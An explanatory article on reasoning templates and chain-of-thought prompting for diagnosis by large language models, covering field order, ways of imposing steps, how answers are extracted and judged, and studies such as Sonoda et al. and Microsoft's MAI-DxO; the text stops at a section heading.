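# Chain-of-thought templates for clinical diagnosis with large language models

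## How a reasoning template is imposed on a model reading a case

A large language model is a computer program fitted to a very large body of writing. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. It generates text by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the passage and recomputing the probabilities. The text a user supplies at the start is the prompt. In research on diagnosis, the prompt usually contains a case vignette, which is a short written summary of a patient's history, examination and test results, followed by a question about the most likely diagnosis.

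A prompt can ask the model for the diagnosis alone, which is direct answering, or tell it to write out intermediate reasoning first, which is called a chain of thought. Free chain of thought leaves the reasoning steps open, while a reasoning template specifies them. A typical template requires a summary of the case, then a differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the findings, usually ranked by likelihood), then the evidence for and against each condition, and then a final diagnosis. Doctors learn to present cases in much the same order, which is a good part of the template's appeal.

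### Origins in arithmetic

Chain-of-thought prompting began in 2022 with school mathematics. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed eight solved problems, with the working written out, before each new question. In this method, called few-shot prompting, the model follows the pattern of the examples and writes out its own working. The largest models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. The gain appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical working and did worse than when they gave only the answer.

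A few months later Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and added one sentence, "Let's think step by step". This raised the accuracy of an OpenAI model of the time from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. It brought no gain on two sets of commonsense questions, and on one of them accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Diagnosis partly resembles both kinds of task. A doctor combines findings, as one combines quantities in a word problem, but also recognises patterns seen before. The 2022 results give little reason to expect that writing out steps helps with recognition.

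Those models are long out of date. Many current ones are reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. Free chain of thought has in that sense become the default, and a template is now often imposed on a model that would have written out its reasoning anyway.

### Why text before the answer can change it

Each new token depends on everything already in the passage, including what the model itself has just written. Call the case x, a particular reasoning text r and an answer a. The probability that the model ends at answer a is then

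p(a | x) = Σ over r of p(r | x) · p(a | x, r)

Here p(r | x) is the probability that the model writes reasoning r after reading case x, and p(a | x, r) is the probability that it gives answer a given both the case and r. Multiplying the two and summing over every possible reasoning text gives the total probability of a. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, use this sum as the starting point for a training method, and they note that it differs from the probability of the same answer when the model writes no reasoning. The two probabilities would agree in a perfectly consistent reasoner, but they may differ in a language model because it computes the direct answer differently. For written reasoning to be useful, according to *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), the direct step from case to answer must be harder to model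 than writing the reasoning and then deriving the answer from it.

A template t changes the first factor, which becomes p(r | x, t). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the diagnosis depends on a rash, that 60% of reasoning texts written without a template mention it, and that the model answers correctly 90% of the time after mentioning it and 30% of the time otherwise. Its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 66%. A template with a heading that requires every examination finding might raise the share of texts that mention the rash to 95%, which would raise accuracy to 87%. A template that makes the model rank conditions by how common they are could instead lower that share to 40%, and accuracy would fall to 54%. Under this formula, a template helps if it makes the model more likely to write reasoning that leads to right answers.

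The template stays in the passage while the model writes its answer, so strictly the second factor also becomes p(a | x, r, t), and an instruction in the template can change the answer even if the reasoning steps stay the same. A single run produces one reasoning text, whereas the sum describes an average over many runs. Researchers sometimes approximate the sum by running the model several times and taking the most common answer, a technique called self-consistency.

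### Why the order of the fields matters

If the prompt asks for the diagnosis before the reasoning, the model generates the diagnosis a from the input x alone, then generates the reasoning r from both x and a. The reasoning can therefore depend on the diagnosis but cannot influence it.

Wei and colleagues (2022) placed the reasoning after the answer as a control, to test whether a chain of thought merely helps a model bring relevant knowledge to bear, in which case its position might not matter. The model scored about the same as with no reasoning. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the same reversal on a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, using three sets of mathematical problems. Putting the answer first reduced accuracy by between 22% and 67% in relative terms, and the model solved only about 23% of the GSM8K problems. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*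 (2026) similarly reports that, on one everyday puzzle, an instruction to state the conclusion first removed the benefit of a reasoning template.

None of these experiments used clinical cases. A model that recognises a disease from two findings may lose much less than one that has to do a sum, so the 67% figure should not be applied to diagnosis. The direction of influence still applies, because it follows from how such models generate text.

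Masked diffusion models are an exception. They start from a blank text of fixed length and fill in all positions by repeated refinement, so they can settle the reasoning before the answer even when the answer comes first in the text. Yu and colleagues found a relative drop of at most 14% in one such model, LLaDA, but a drop of up to 46% in another derived from a left-to-right model.

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before any visible output, so even a diagnosis in the first visible field comes after a great deal of text. The labelled steps below it are then a write-up of a diagnosis already made. Steps that come before the diagnosis can influence it, but they may have had little effect, and whether they did has to be tested empirically.

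### Ways of imposing the steps

The simplest method is to list the steps in the prompt. Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) compared five prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*. One prompt began "Use step by step deduction to create a differential diagnosis", followed by an instruction to give the correct response. Such an instruction takes only a line to write, but nothing enforces it, so the model can merge two steps, skip one, or name its diagnosis in the first sentence.

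Worked examples show a model the form its reasoning should take. Each of Savage and colleagues' prompts also contained two solved cases, with a rationale in the desired style. But examples convey more than the order of steps. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ER-Reason, a set of emergency department cases whose reference diagnoses are often as broad as "fever, unspecified fever cause". A small medical model, medgemma, scored 26.7% when its prompt included a few solved cases with reasoning, which equalled the score of the much stronger GPT-5 mini running under the researchers' own elaborate system. The researchers attribute this result to the examples having revealed how specific a diagnosis should be. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, scored lower with examples (14.0%) than with free chain of thought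 (16.7%). So when a template that comes with examples beats a prompt without them, the template's steps may not have contributed to the improvement.

A third method marks the parts of the answer with tags or a data schema. Tags are named markers that open and close a section, as in XML. *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic tool for medical learners* describes a prompt for quiz cases that combined tags with role-play and a breakdown of the task into parts. In *MedCaseReasoning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model turn published case reports into test cases, using tags to separate the presentation, the diagnostic reasoning and the final diagnosis. The final diagnosis section could contain only a single disease name.

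A schema is a stricter template that lists named fields in a fixed order, commonly in the JSON data format. Some software enforces the schema by blocking any token that would break the format. This guarantees that a field called "evidence against" is filled in, but not that its content is true. Programmers also tend to order fields to suit the program that reads them, and Yu and colleagues give JSON schemas as an example of how an answer ends up before the material it should rest on.

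Researchers can also split the work into separate passes, so that the model finishes one step before it receives the request for the next. Sonoda, Kurokawa and colleagues (2024) did this with radiology quiz cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Structured clinical reasoning prompt enhances LLM's diagnostic capabilities*. In the first pass, the model summarised the case under twelve categories, including patient information, family history, laboratory results and imaging findings. In the second, it reasoned from a differential to the most likely diagnosis and the next two. In one variant, the model received only the summary in the second pass, without the original case. Any summarising step can omit details, and in this variant the model could not recover them.

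Presenting a case over several prompts lets the researcher control what information the model has at each step. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* had the models rank three possible diagnoses from the history alone, then gave them the test results, and then asked for a final diagnosis. A model that receives the whole vignette at once already has the test results when it writes what is supposed to be its initial differential.

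The system that You and colleagues built takes the idea furthest, dividing the template among several prompts that ordinary program code runs in sequence. The model first picks the relevant medical specialists. In further calls, it plays those specialists, proposing diagnoses and testing them by altering a finding in the case and measuring how much its confidence in the diagnosis changes. If confidence hardly changes, the finding was giving the diagnosis little support. In a last call, the model weighs the discussion and decides.

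The remaining way to impose a template is to train the model on it. Hsu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RGPO*, generated five reasoning texts for each question and gave every diagnostic text the same four headings, "Case Summary", "Clinical Significance", "Differential Diagnosis" and "Most Likely Diagnosis". Other language models scored the texts for coverage, factual accuracy and redundancy. The researchers dropped the lowest-ranked text and used the ranking of the rest to adjust the model. Wu and colleagues trained on a looser structure. They took the reasons doctors had given in case reports for accepting or rejecting each diagnosis and joined them into a continuous narrative. In the formula, training changes p(r | x) itself rather than adding a condition t as a prompt does, so the model uses the preferred form without being asked. Both groups report gains in accuracy, which are the main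 argument for training in structure.

### One case answered three ways

The case below is shortened from a licensing-exam question that Savage and colleagues used in their prompts. The three answers, which were invented rather than generated by a model, illustrate how the forms differ.

> An 80-year-old woman suddenly becomes breathless shortly after surgery for a broken hip. She is drowsy and confused. Her temperature is 38.6 °C, her pulse is 135 and her oxygen saturation is 81%. She has scattered petechiae (pinpoint spots of bleeding under the skin) on her chest. An ECG shows a fast but otherwise normal rhythm.

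Direct answering:

> Fat embolism syndrome.

Free chain of thought:

> The patient has just had surgery for a fracture and is now short of oxygen and confused, with petechiae on her chest. Fat from the bone marrow can enter the blood and lodge in the lungs and brain, which would explain these findings. The most likely diagnosis is fat embolism syndrome.

Four labelled steps:

> **Summary:** An 80-year-old woman developed sudden breathlessness, confusion, fever, low oxygen and petechiae soon after hip surgery. **Differential diagnosis:** (1) fat embolism syndrome, (2) pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), (3) aspiration pneumonia (from inhaled stomach contents), (4) heart attack. **Evidence for and against:** The fracture, confusion and petechiae support fat embolism, and nothing clearly counts against it. Recent surgery and sudden breathlessness support pulmonary embolism, but the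 petechiae count against it. Fever and low oxygen support aspiration pneumonia, but the absence of vomiting counts against it. Her age supports a heart attack, but the ECG counts against it. **Final diagnosis:** Fat embolism syndrome.

All three end at the same diagnosis, so a marker who looks only at the last line gives them the same mark. The direct answer gives a doctor only the name of the diagnosis to check. Free chain of thought shows which findings the text connects to the diagnosis and states a mechanism that a doctor can confirm or dispute, but it leaves out the alternatives. A blood clot in the lungs is a common and dangerous cause of sudden breathlessness after hip surgery, and a reader cannot tell from the free version whether that possibility played any part in the answer. The free chain-of-thought rationale that Savage and colleagues wrote for this case also omits the alternatives,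 going straight from surgery, petechiae and a new need for oxygen to fat embolism.

The labelled version lists the clot and gives a reason for ranking it lower. A doctor who thinks petechiae are weak evidence against a clot can see exactly where to disagree. Omissions are also easier to spot, because a missing disease leaves the list visibly short.

The format encouraged an error in the same version, which counts "the absence of vomiting" as evidence against aspiration pneumonia even though the vignette doesn't mention vomiting. Because the heading required evidence against every condition, missing information was treated as a negative finding. Sonoda and colleagues anticipated this problem at the summary stage by instructing the model to write "No information provided" under any category the case did not cover. Few templates include a similar option for evidence or alternatives.

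A template that requires numbers also invites a model to fill them in without support. One rationale by Savage and colleagues works through this case using Bayesian inference, which updates a probability as evidence arrives. The probability of fat embolism starts at 0.05% and rises to 5% with the petechiae, 10% with the confusion and 60% with the recent surgery. The petechiae therefore multiply the odds about a hundredfold, and the confusion roughly doubles them. These figures look like measurements, but the prompt gives no source for any of them. A model that imitates the example will produce similarly unsourced figures.

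Labels can also make a text look more deliberate than it was. The model could have been certain of fat embolism from the word "petechiae" onwards and written three rivals only to fill out the list, and the four headings would look the same. When a reasoning model's full chain of thought is hidden, a template governs only the part that the user sees. Wu and colleagues could not score the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, for example, because the company does not release the full chain of thought. o3 will write reasoning on request, but they did not treat that as the reasoning behind its diagnosis.

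### How researchers extract and mark the answer

Every accuracy figure for a template depends on how a person or program extracts the diagnosis from the model's output and judges whether it is correct.

Extracting the final answer from a model's output is easy for arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Kojima and colleagues fed the reasoning back to the model with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" and took the first number that followed, so "probably 375 and 376" was recorded as 375. Free-text diagnoses don't follow a simple pattern, so researchers either require a tagged final field or use a second model to extract the diagnosis. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to extract the items of each differential, the final diagnosis and the position of a given disease in the list. A clinician who checked the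 extraction and annotation prompts found precision of at least 0.95 and recall of at least 0.96.

The way a program extracts answers from a model's output can bias a comparison of prompts. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, found that output was substantially harder to parse when the reasoning came before the answer. Further training on the desired format largely removed the parsing errors. If a program scores an answer it cannot find as wrong, some of the apparent loss of accuracy from reasoning first is due to formatting. A template with a clearly marked final field has a scoring advantage over free chain of thought because its answer is easier to find.

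Savage and colleagues then had two physicians mark each answer without knowing which prompt had produced it, and a third settled disagreements. They accepted a response only if it was "equally correct and specific" compared with the reference. In the illustrated case, "fat embolism" and "fat embolism syndrome" should both count as correct, and "pulmonary embolism" should not, though it shares a word with them and affects the same organ. "Embolism after hip surgery" would be too vague. The markers agreed on 97% to 99% of answers.

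Physicians are slow and expensive markers, so many recent studies use a language model as the judge. The judges' prompts vary a good deal in strictness. Wu and colleagues used a one-line yes-or-no question containing the predicted and true diagnoses. *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026), a study of clinical models in Brazilian Portuguese, told its judge to accept a diagnosis that is "identical or clinically equivalent" and to return a verdict with a short justification. Neither prompt mentions specificity, so a lenient judge could accept a vague answer such as "embolism after hip surgery".

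*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement between LLM judges and doctors of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks such as extracting facts from records, but only 0.47 to 0.71 for diagnosis and safety. Doctors agreed with one another only slightly more on diagnosis and safety, at 0.57 to 0.73. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, compared judges on hard published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* using the Bond score, a scale from 0 to 5 on which a differential that includes the correct diagnosis earns 5. GPT-5's score was within one point of the physicians' score on 87% of answers, while two physicians' scores were that close on 92%.

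Physicians gave the same answers a mean score of 88%, while GPT-5 gave them 80% and Claude Opus 4.6 gave them 71%. Accuracy figures from different judges therefore cannot be compared when they differ by only a few points. Two prompts are easier to compare when the same judge marks both, provided that the judge does not favour the style of one of them.

The last choice is how many guesses to allow. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's first choice is correct, and top-k accuracy is the share in which the correct diagnosis is among its first k. Buckley and colleagues showed how much a longer list can raise the score by giving GPT-5 only the opening of each case, at most 50 tokens (about 40 words). The correct diagnosis was in the model's top ten for 42% of cases, in its top three for 14% and in first place for 12%. A template with a heading for the differential always produces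 a list, while direct answering produces one diagnosis, so top-10 marking allows the template up to ten guesses and the direct answer only one. The template would therefore score higher even if the reasoning had contributed nothing.

Allowing repeated attempts inflates accuracy in a similar way. Wu and colleagues report "10-shot" accuracy, which counts a case as correct if any of ten separate attempts succeeds. Elsewhere, the term usually means that the prompt includes ten worked examples. OpenAI's o3 scored 47.0% with one attempt and 64.5% with ten.

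### Where opinions divide

People who use or study these templates hold four broad views of their value. Some expect a model to reach the right diagnosis more often if it organises a case as a doctor would. Others think accuracy stays about the same, but that the template is worth having because a doctor can check the steps. Others argue that required steps reduce accuracy by pushing a model away from reasoning that would have worked better. And some researchers would remove the structure from the prompt and train it into the model.

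The disagreement is over three factual questions: whether templates raise diagnostic accuracy, whether the written steps produce the answer, and whether doctors who read the steps make better decisions.

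## The argument that templates make diagnoses more accurate

Medical schools teach students to gather and organise a patient's findings before they name a disease. This helps guard against premature closure, where a doctor stops looking once one diagnosis seems to fit, and anchoring, where a doctor interprets later evidence in light of a first impression. A language model can make similar errors, and there is reason to expect them because everything it writes after naming a disease depends partly on that name. A template that has the model list the findings first, and then several candidate conditions, delays the choice of a diagnosis until the text contains material that could count against it.

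The argument is most convincing when a model misses a disease it can describe correctly if asked, because its reasoning left out the one finding in the vignette that points to that disease. More medical knowledge wouldn't prevent this error, but a heading that makes the model write the finding down might, as in the earlier example of the rash. The argument therefore depends on two factual premises: that models often miss diagnoses because they overlook findings, not because they lack medical knowledge, and that they overlook more with free chain of thought than with a template. A reasoning model that goes through every finding unprompted would have little to gain from a template.

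Nearly every template requires the model to write a differential diagnosis, which complicates the argument. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in *JAMA Network Open* by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, who found that leading models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at generating a differential. Supporters of templates can see this as a weakness that a template would correct, but a heading only makes the model write a list, without making it better at thinking of candidates. A list that lacks the right disease could also lead the model away from a diagnosis it would have recognised directly.

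### Interviewing a simulated patient

*Large Language Models Perform Diagnostic Reasoning* (Wu, Chen and Chen, 2023) reports an early test of the idea on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from late 2022. The model played a doctor who interviews a patient and then chooses among 49 diagnoses. The same model played the patient, answering from a profile of symptoms and history in DDXPlus, a dataset of simulated patients. The doctor had to give a diagnosis after at most eight turns. A physician checked 100 of the simulated patient's replies and judged 95 faithful to the profile.

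Both versions of the prompt contained two complete interviews as worked examples. In the standard version, the doctor asked one question after another. In the Diagnostic-Reasoning Chain of Thought (DR-CoT) version, the doctor listed the findings so far and a ranked differential before almost every question. One example interview is with an 81-year-old woman who has a cough. The differential starts with more than a dozen conditions and shrinks to four once she has reported a fever and a sore throat and denied being breathless. The interview ends with a diagnosis of influenza after she mentions extreme tiredness.

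DR-CoT improved accuracy by 15% on 200 patients whose first complaint was a cough, as in the examples. On another 200 patients, half of whom first complained of breathlessness and half of a runny nose, the gain reached 18%. It is unclear from the paper's text whether these are percentage points or relative gains, and the underlying accuracies appear only in charts. The researchers call the 18% a "gap", which suggests percentage points but isn't conclusive.

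With so few patients, whether the 18% gain is absolute or relative affects how easily chance could explain it. If baseline accuracy were 50%, a gain of 18 percentage points would bring it to 68%, whereas a relative gain of 18% would bring it to 59%. In a sample of 100, chance could easily produce the 9-point difference but would rarely produce the 18-point one.

Both prompts included sample interviews and the full list of permitted diagnoses, so DR-CoT gave the model no extra guidance on how specific an answer should be. But a physician wrote the differentials in DR-CoT's examples, and they contain medical knowledge that the standard prompt lacked. The gain persisted among the patients with other first complaints. This is only a partial check on the effect of that knowledge, because the example differentials for a cough name several causes of a runny nose, such as allergic sinusitis.

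A more serious limitation is that the experiment had no free chain-of-thought arm, in which the model would reason step by step without a template. The standard prompt elicited no written reasoning, and models of that generation, including GPT-3.5, could gain from free chain of thought alone. The experiment therefore supports writing out some reasoning, but it can't separate that benefit from the benefit of following a doctor's order of steps.

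Part of the improvement probably came from better questions. A physician compared 40 pairs of interviews without seeing the prompts, and in 35 pairs judged the DR-CoT questions more critical to the diagnosis. This is plausible because a model that has just listed the remaining candidate diagnoses can choose a question that distinguishes between them. The template can't help in this way when the model receives a finished vignette, because the model then asks no questions.

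### Summarising the case before diagnosing it

Sonoda and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of a template, because the model in their baseline arm also reasoned. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, the text of 322 consecutive cases and compared three arms. The cases were published between 1998 and 2023 in Diagnosis Please, a monthly quiz for radiology experts in the journal *Radiology*.

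The baseline prompt instructed the model to go "step by step" from a differential to the most likely diagnosis and the next two. This was mostly free chain of thought, but it already included a differential, so the experiment tests the value of a summary more than the value of a full template. In the second arm, the model first wrote the twelve-category summary described earlier, which also covered medications, symptoms and vital signs, among other things, and then answered almost the same question. In the third arm, a new session received only the summary.

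| Arm | First choice correct | Correct diagnosis in top three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free chain of thought | 182 of 322 (56.5%) | 214 of 322 (66.5%) |
| Summary, then diagnosis | 195 of 322 (60.6%) | 227 of 322 (70.5%) |
| Summary alone | 181 of 322 (56.2%) | 211 of 322 (65.5%) |

The same cases went through all three arms, so the researchers used McNemar's test, which considers only the cases on which two arms differ. The baseline and the summary-then-diagnosis arm both got 168 first choices right and both got 113 wrong. That leaves 41 cases. Adding the summary gained 27 that the baseline had missed and lost 14 that the baseline had solved. If the summary had no real effect, each of the 41 would be equally likely to fall on either side, and the test measures how far the split departs from even:

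(27 − 14)² / (27 + 14) = 169 / 41 = 4.12

This corresponds to the paper's p-value of 0.042, meaning that a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

The result's statistical significance is fragile. Statisticians often apply a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring. This lowers the statistic to 3.51 and raises p to 0.061. Even without the correction, p would have been 0.058 if the markers had accepted the baseline's answer in one of the 27 gained cases. Two radiologists, one of them a trainee, did the marking, and the paper doesn't mention concealing from them which arm had produced each answer. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.2 to 7.9 percentage points, so the data are compatible with almost no benefit and with a substantial one.

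The evidence for the top-three result is stronger. With the summary, the model gained 18 cases and lost 5, which gives a statistic of 7.35 and p = 0.007 (the paper reports 0.005). With the correction, p is still 0.012. Both arms had to name three diagnoses, so a longer list can't explain the difference.

The summary-only arm is the most informative part of the experiment because it tests whether organising the information is enough to improve the diagnosis. The model that received only the organised summary scored one case lower than the baseline model, which received the original prose. It gained 24 correct first choices and lost 25. Accuracy improved only when the model had both the summary and the original text.

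Sonoda and colleagues offer two explanations. The summary may have left out details that the model needed, or seeing the history in two forms may itself have helped. The first is compatible with the argument for templates, because good organisation could have produced the 24 gains and omissions the 25 losses. It is also a reason to keep the original case after the summary step. The second is less favourable to templates. If the benefit comes from presenting the case twice, an unstructured paraphrase or a repeated copy of the vignette might do as well as the twelve categories, but the study tested neither.

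Apart from summarising, the arms also differed in the role given to the model. The summary instruction began by telling the model that it was an experienced diagnostic radiologist, while the baseline prompt asked it to act as a hypothetical physician. In the summary-only arm, the fresh session no longer contained the radiologist instruction. So the one arm that did better was also the only one in which that instruction was still in the context when the model made the diagnosis. A few words of context can affect accuracy. Sonoda and colleagues cite earlier work in which telling a model that its cases came from a journal quiz raised accuracy, and telling it that they came from primary care lowered it.

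Case 176 illustrates how the answer could change. The patient had a recurrent rash, which doctors had diagnosed as an acute neutrophilic dermatosis (a skin inflammation with many neutrophils, a type of white blood cell). The patient then developed sudden neurological symptoms, and an MRI showed lesions in the midbrain. The correct diagnosis was neuro-Sweet syndrome, in which Sweet's syndrome, a neutrophilic dermatosis, also affects the nervous system.

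With free chain of thought, the model concluded that the rash was probably erythema nodosum, a skin condition common in Behçet's disease. Behçet's is an inflammatory disorder that typically causes mouth and genital ulcers and can also affect the brain. The model diagnosed neuro-Behçet's disease and did not list neuro-Sweet syndrome. After writing the summary, it connected the rash to Sweet's syndrome, ranked neuro-Sweet first and moved Behçet's to second because the patient had no ulcers.

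This fits the argument for templates well, because the model evidently knew of the disease and only changed how it interpreted one finding. But the model that received only the summary went back to neuro-Behçet's disease and described the rash as consistent with it, so listing the rash under a heading was not enough even in this case. Sonoda and colleagues also chose this case because the arms disagreed and the result favoured the summary. Their paper gives no comparable account of any of the 14 cases that went the other way.

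They acknowledge that the practical effect may be modest, given how often the arms agreed. They ran each arm once, with the model's randomness setting at zero, which reduces variation between runs but does not eliminate it. Without a second run of the baseline to show how many answers change when the prompt stays the same, nobody can tell how many of the 41 changed answers were due to the summary.

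### A panel of doctors played by one model

The best recent evidence for imposed structure comes from the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). The preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) described the system. *Science* published the peer-reviewed study under the same title on 22 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

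Nori, Daswani and colleagues built a benchmark, SDBench, from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to their project page, *SDBench*, the system under test starts with a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. One case in the preprint opens with little more than a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever and respiratory failure. At each turn, the system can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and releases only what the system requests. If the published case lacks a result, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic one, because the researchers found in pilot studies that the reply "Not Available" revealed which lines of inquiry were unproductive. A third model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as correct, and the benchmark also adds up the estimated price of the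 tests.

MAI-DxO has a single language model play five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely conditions and updates their probabilities after each new finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser selects up to three tests per round that best separate the leading candidates.
- Dr. Challenger looks for contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could prove the favourite wrong.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests where they would give the same information.
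- Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The panel debates and then agrees on the next question, test or diagnosis. Several of its members' jobs correspond to headings in an ordinary template. Dr. Hypothesis handles the differential, and Dr. Challenger handles the evidence against it. The main difference from an ordinary template is that the model repeats these jobs every time it receives new information.

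For comparison, the researchers in the preprint gave the same models a minimal prompt. It explained how to tag a question, a test and a diagnosis, and told the model to gather enough information, but it prescribed no reasoning steps. This comparison, rather than the one with doctors that led the news coverage, tests the effect of the template's structure, and its result is much less dramatic.

In *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов*, a Russian report on the *Science* study, Antipov (2026) writes that GPT-5 solved 78.9% of the 304 cases alone and 83.2% with MAI-DxO. Doctors with access to reference works and the internet solved 36.1%. GPT-5 alone therefore led the doctors by about 43 percentage points, and adding MAI-DxO increased the lead to about 47. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, similarly attributes much of the system's ability to the underlying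 model and a further gain to the added structure.

The structure itself contributed 4.3 points, or about 13 cases. By the uncorrected McNemar calculation, a net gain of 13 cases gives a p-value below 0.05 only if the two versions differed in correctness on 43 cases or fewer. The preprint reports significance tests for an earlier set of models. In that set, OpenAI's o3 rose from 78.6% to 81.9%, a gain of about ten cases that was not statistically significant. Combining several independent panels raised o3 to 85.5%, a significant gain, but that version also benefited from repeated attempts followed by a selection step.

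Weaker models gained more. The models in the preprint improved on the plain prompt by an average of 11 percentage points, and the gain was significant for all of them except o3 and o4-mini, both reasoning models from OpenAI. Nori and colleagues suggest that an explicit differential and a systematic choice of tests help weaker models with reasoning they do poorly on their own. The design also seems to work on new cases. The developers kept the 56 most recent cases hidden until they had finished the system, and its advantage held on those.

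If templates help weaker models because those models skip steps that stronger ones take unprompted, the case for templates weakens as models improve. The GPT-5 result suggests that a strong model can still benefit somewhat. It offers less support for the idea that good diagnosis requires a template, since GPT-5 was right nearly four times in five without one.

The individual cases the researchers inspected support the account of how structure helps. With the plain prompt, o3 seemed to anchor on its first impression, while the panel more often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis and changed it. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. With the plain prompt, o3 settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. With the panel, exposure to toxins came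 up in the first round, a question to the patient about hand sanitiser followed, and a targeted test confirmed the answer, at a cost of $795.

字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, describes another example from the *Science* study. A patient had months of falls and leg weakness, along with easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone ran a series of tests for nerve disorders and settled on an explanation that combined several factors. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums and lost teeth to an earlier gastric bypass and a diet low in fruit, proposed scurvy and confirmed it with a vitamin C test. GPT-5's error is unlikely to have come from a lack of knowledge about scurvy. It built the whole investigation around the leg weakness, which is the kind of error a template is supposed to prevent. These are selected examples, however, and the preprint doesn't report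 how often the panel's challenges corrected a wrong diagnosis or led the model to abandon a correct one.

Structure affected the choice of tests more than the final answer. In the preprint, MAI-DxO lowered o3's average estimated test cost by a statistically significant 40%, from $7,850 to $4,735, while accuracy rose by only 3.3 points. Antipov reports that the later GPT-5 version reached 79.6% accuracy at $1,303 a case, compared with 83.2% at $5,431 without a spending limit. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), a version that scored 81% cost less than half as much as the systems Microsoft compared it with. As with DR-CoT, much of the benefit concerns how the model gathers evidence, which a template for reading a complete vignette can't improve.

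The 4.3 points also can't be used to estimate what a template would add, because MAI-DxO combines a repeated differential with assigned roles, a debate, an instruction to seek disconfirming tests and an explicit concern for cost. The model also writes much more text than the plain prompt requires. Physicians helped design the system, and its developers refined it on most of the benchmark's cases, whereas the baseline prompt was deliberately simple. The five variants in the preprint differ in their budgets, the actions they allow and how many panels run at once. None removes an individual role, so we can't tell from the results whether Dr. Challenger matters more than Dr. Hypothesis, or whether one prompt with the same headings would have worked equally well.

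The benchmark also has limits. Every patient in the difficult set had a disease, so a system that always looks for a rare explanation isn't penalized for suspecting illness in healthy people. Microsoft also tested MAI-DxO on 325 emergency department cases, where it scored 80.3% and doctors scored 46.8%, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the structure from that of the model. Antipov notes that all 15 authors work for Microsoft and own its shares, and that no independent group has repeated the results. The company plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to compare MAI-DxO's assessments with those of physicians. To measure what the panel contributes, researchers would also need to run the same model without it.

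## The argument that templates make reasoning checkable without raising accuracy

Some supporters of templates argue that they make a model's reasoning easier to check. As the hip surgery example showed, a doctor can find more to dispute in a written differential than in the name of a disease alone. On this view, a template is worth using even if accuracy stays the same, so the small accuracy gains that strong models get from templates are a weak objection.

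Savage and colleagues argued in January 2024 that GPT-4 could set out its reasoning in a doctor's format without losing accuracy, and that a doctor could use that reasoning to judge whether to trust the answer. They had hypothesized that prompts modelled on doctors' reasoning would make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more accurate than free chain of thought, but the results did not support this.

An exam question in the 2023 preprint by Savage and colleagues is a strong example of a template making a wrong answer easier to check. A 30-year-old woman with asthma has a cough and a fever. She was hiking in Mississippi ten days ago, and fluid washed from her lungs contains immune cells filled with a fungus. The correct diagnosis is histoplasmosis, a fungal infection found around the Mississippi River. With free chain of thought, GPT-3.5 went through her symptoms and test results and diagnosed Valley fever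 (coccidioidomycosis), an infection caused by a different fungus that lives in the dry south-west of the United States. With the differential prompt, it made the same wrong diagnosis, but it also listed five candidates, none of them histoplasmosis, and gave the Mississippi trip as a reason for its choice. A doctor could catch the missing candidate and the mistake about geography, neither of which appeared in the free chain-of-thought answer.

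The argument holds more generally only if the template does not lower accuracy and flaws in the written steps are more common when the diagnosis is wrong. Even then, only trials with doctors can show whether reading the steps improves their decisions.

### Five prompts and two sets of cases

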